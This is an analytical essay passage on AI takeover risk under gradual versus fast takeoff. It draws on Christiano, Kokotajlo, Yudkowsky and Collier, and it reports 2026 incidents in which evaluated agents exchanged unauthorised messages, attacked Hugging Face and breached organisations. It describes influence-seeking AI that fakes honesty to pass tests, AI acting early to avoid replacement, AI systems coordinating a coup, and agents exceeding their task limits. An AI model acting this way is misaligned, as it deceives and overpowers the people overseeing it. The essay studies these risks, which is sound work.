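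The first scenario starts from the fact that machine learning works best on goals that somebody can measure quickly. A police force, for example, might use AI to reduce complaints and make residents say they feel safer. Preventing crime would improve both numbers, but so would suppressing complaints and hiding the force's failures. As AI gets better at finding strategies, more of them will improve the numbers without preventing crime. Companies that maximise profit and politicians who want to appear effective have the same problem.

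At first, people will notice these failures and choose better measures or ban particular abuses. Christiano expects this work to eventually become too complicated for people, who will then give it to AI, which also needs a measurable goal. Most people may be getting richer in the meantime, so experts could reasonably disagree about whether anything is wrong. A country that slows down will fall behind its rivals. There may never be a day when everyone agrees that people have lost control.

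The second way involves AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Training keeps whatever performs well, and an AI that wants influence will perform well because that is how it gets people to rely on it. Testing for honesty may not help, since such an AI would also benefit from looking honest. Christiano did not know how often training would produce these systems. They might be common, because many different goals would lead an AI to seek influence and few goals match the intended one. But training changes a system gradually, so it may have learned roughly the right goal before it is clever enough to benefit from seeking influence.

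If influence-seeking systems spread, they will behave well for as long as they depend on people. Christiano thought people would probably lose control during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems would fail and set off other failures, and people would be unable to recover. By then, the influence-seeking systems would put their position after the collapse ahead of cooperating with existing institutions. People could also lose control quietly, for example if generals gave an order and found that their automated forces ignored it.

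Some readers read this as a fairly peaceful decline. A commenter on the essay objected that any effective army would be automated by that point, so AI that turned against people could defeat them by force. In a February 2023 talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said he imagined takeover in a world where very few people understand the most important domains.

The first story seems less certain to end in disaster than the second. AI can also help people notice manipulation, and Christiano expects this help to fall behind only because it is harder to measure and so harder to train. The second story is more worrying because it shows how a slow takeoff could end in a sudden catastrophe. Output might double over four years, as he predicts, and the collapse could still take a week. He thought a fast enough takeoff would bring the same basic problems, but inside one laboratory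 instead of across the world.

### Whether one project could still pull ahead

Gradual progress should make it harder for one actor to dominate, because rivals will have systems nearly as good. Kokotajlo (2019) challenged this in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast, and still gave at least a 30 per cent chance that one project would be able to take over the world.

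He argued from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later designs made those ships obsolete in turn. He concluded that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should give the same advantage. Leads of that length are common in technology, and secrets can last that long. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb.

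In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew the central argument. He had assumed that a three-year lead would still be three years after progress sped up. But suppose a field makes 10 discoveries a year and the leading project has kept 30 secret, which puts it three years ahead. If the field speeds up to 100 discoveries a year, the project's rivals can catch up in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the project would need 300 secret discoveries. Kokotajlo thought this would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

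The correction makes dominance by one company less likely, especially if most discoveries are public. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30 per cent of the important research at the start of a multi-year takeoff could probably gain a decisive advantage. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead and win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company might not have to fight a government if it could gain control of one through lobbying and activism, and that by then AI might control the company.

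He had also come to think that the most plausible disaster was a version of Christiano's second story. He read "correlated automation failure", Christiano's phrase for the final collapse, as a euphemism for a coup in which AI systems act together. Such a coup would not require any one project to be ahead.

### Competition among many systems

If nobody dominates, people will have to live with many powerful AI systems at once. A reader of *Takeoff speeds* thought this might be worse in some ways than a fast takeoff. A safe AI would only need to be strong enough to stop people from building a dangerous one after a fast takeoff, but after a slow one it might have to compete with dangerous systems that already existed, and safety measures could make it slower or weaker than them. Christiano agreed that neither situation was strictly easier. He said some safety plans work only if takeoff is fast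 and others only if it is slow, and he didn't expect either kind to do well in a messy real world.

Rivalry also affects how people respond to failures, since a company that stops to investigate one may lose customers to a company that doesn't. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

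Many AI systems would also not necessarily keep each other in check. Companies often adapt one underlying model for many uses, and the adapted versions could share the same hidden flaw. A commenter on *What failure looks like* suggested that AI systems could also merge or adopt identical goals, and so avoid the disputes that limit the size of human organisations. Some countries might forbid this, but others would permit it to gain an advantage, and one AI could end up running a whole economy. Christiano agreed that this could make his scenarios worse. A gradual takeoff with many competing AIs could therefore still end with one of them in charge.

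### Whether warnings would come

The main hope in a gradual takeoff is for *warning shots*, failures serious enough to alarm people but small enough to recover from. *What failure looks like* gives possible examples, such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears. Christiano feared that society might be unable to organise a response before something like this happened. He also noted that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one.

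If Yudkowsky is right that a hostile AI will act only once it can hide everything, it will try not to give any warning. If the AI becomes good at deceiving people and judging its own chances before it becomes capable of taking over, it will wait until it is likely to win, and its first attempt may succeed.

A warning could still come in several ways. An AI may overestimate its chances and get caught, or researchers may expose its intentions in a test. An AI may also act early because its makers are about to replace it. Even a 5 per cent chance of success would then give it a reason to try, unless it expects its replacement to want the same things.

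In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky described a more ordinary way to miss a warning. An AI that only partly understands its situation starts avoiding behaviour its operators dislike. He said the operators will probably be pleased and think they have a good AI, and that if they become alarmed instead and stop, somebody else will carry on.

He also doubted that governments would respond sensibly to a warning they did notice. The Covid pandemic was a fairly predictable emergency, but rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had enough for themselves. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls an April 2022 post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, in which Yudkowsky said humanity was not going to solve alignment "or even try very hard".

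The Covid example shows that a clear warning does not guarantee a good response. But warnings can still be useful, since governments paid for vaccines and companies produced them within a year. Even a response that slow and clumsy could help in a takeoff that lasts several years.

### Is there only one attempt?

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people have only one real attempt at making a superintelligence safe. Engineers usually learn from failures, but in their view nobody would survive a failed attempt. Collier's review in Asterisk, *More Was Possible*, traces the book's basic story to writing from 2005 to 2008, before most of today's safety researchers entered the field. Many of them accept some parts of the story and reject others.

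Collier thinks the argument depends on an intelligence explosion. *Contra Collier on IABIED* quotes her as writing that if progress is continuous, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal". It responds that the "It" in the book's title means a misaligned superintelligence able to take over the world, so a failure with a weaker AI doesn't count as an attempt. Collier replied in the comments that she never claimed gradual progress would definitely save anybody. She thinks there is a strong argument that it might, and that the book doesn't deal with that argument adequately.

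Christiano had already separated the two claims in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agrees that people have to succeed on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn something from experiments and failures beforehand. This seems right, and it makes the dispute about how well lessons from weaker AI will apply to AI that could take over.

Some lessons from earlier AIs should apply well to later ones. Researchers can learn which training methods produce deception, how to read a network's internal workings, and how to use one AI to check another. Other lessons may fail when they are most needed. An AI that behaves well only because it would otherwise get caught gives the same test results as a trustworthy one, until getting caught is no longer a threat to it. Christiano's own account of influence-seeking AI is one of the best explanations of why passing many tests might be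 weak evidence that an AI can be trusted.

A gradual takeoff also leaves time for AI methods to change. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* expresses sympathy for the claim that everyone would die if somebody built superintelligence with techniques like today's. But the book it reviews often drops the condition about techniques, and the review calls the step from the narrower claim to the broader one dubious. The longer a takeoff lasts, the less safe it is to assume that its last stage will use today's techniques.

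These arguments don't show that AI will be safe. In the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill said he did not think everything would be fine if AI kept to its current trends. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares were not arguing for a 10 per cent chance of ruin. Someone can reject their near-certainty and still think the risk is higher than anyone would accept when boarding an aeroplane.

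### The warnings of 2026

The events of 2026 are a first test of whether warnings come and how people respond to them. Between July 11 and 13, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of the agents' hacking ability (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, August 2026). Hugging Face made the attack public on July 16, and on July 20 OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

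METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged unauthorised messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation would score them. That is closer to Christiano's first story, in which AI pursues a measure too hard, than to his second. But he warned that the two stories are not sharply distinct, and coordination among hundreds of agents is one reason the second is frightening.

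Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The tests went back to April, so the public learned about some of these events months after they happened.

Both companies slowed down. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, Axios, August 2026) and held back its largest planned training run until August 28 (*Path to Astra*, OpenAI, September 2026). Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic, August 2026). On September 3, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model.

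Later that month OpenAI disclosed further incidents and announced a wider pause covering its most capable models (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, Press Trust of India, September 2026). It also shelved the October release of its next model because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its assigned tasks in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Reuters, September 2026). Believers in gradual progress hope for this kind of response, in which a company finds a problem by testing and gives up a release because of it.

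The government's response was weaker. A senator opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack (*OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, Axios, September 2026), and OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules (*OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, Reuters, September 2026). On September 29, President Trump and six technology companies instead signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, Associated Press, September 2026). Trump also promised never to "stifle" AI (*Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*, Associated Press, September 2026).

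Much of a short takeoff could pass before AI laws take effect. A European law that came into force in July postponed the duties on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). A three-year takeoff that began today would be more than half over by August 2028.

So far, warnings have come before any catastrophe, and they have changed what companies do. This counts against the idea that people will see nothing until the end. It is weaker evidence about AI that is good at hiding, because people only know about the agents they caught. The response also fits Yudkowsky's pessimism better than Christiano's hopes, since most of it has been temporary and voluntary. But three months is a short time to judge governments on, and these incidents killed nobody. A more harmful one might lead to stronger rules.

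### Rapid catastrophe and total catastrophe

Suppose, using probabilities invented for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 50 per cent if takeoff is fast and 20 per cent if it is slow, and that one or the other is certain to happen. If Christiano's arguments persuade someone to lower the chance of a fast takeoff from 70 per cent to 30 per cent, their estimate of the overall risk falls from 41 per cent to 29 per cent.

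| | Fast takeoff 70% likely | Fast takeoff 30% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe after a fast takeoff | 70% × 50% = 35% | 30% × 50% = 15% |
| Catastrophe after a slow takeoff | 30% × 20% = 6% | 70% × 20% = 14% |
| Total | 41% | 29% |

The risk of a catastrophe after a fast takeoff falls by 20 percentage points. The total risk of catastrophe falls by only 12 points, because a slow takeoff has become more likely and has its own dangers.

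The fall in the total risk equals the fall in the probability of a fast takeoff multiplied by the difference between the two risks. Here that is 40 per cent of 30 points, or 12 points. If both risks were 50 per cent, the total would stay at 50 per cent however unlikely a fast takeoff became. If competition made slow takeoffs more dangerous than fast ones, the total would rise. For example, with a risk of 30 per cent after a fast takeoff and 40 per cent after a slow one, the same change in probability would raise the total from 33 to 37 per cent.

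Christiano did not divide his estimate of AI takeover risk by takeoff speed. Suppose he still gave a fast takeoff a 30 per cent chance in 2023, as he had the year before, and thought AI takeover twice as likely after one as otherwise. His total of 22 per cent would then imply a risk of about 34 per cent after a fast takeoff and 17 per cent otherwise. Slightly more than half of the total risk would come from futures without a fast takeoff.
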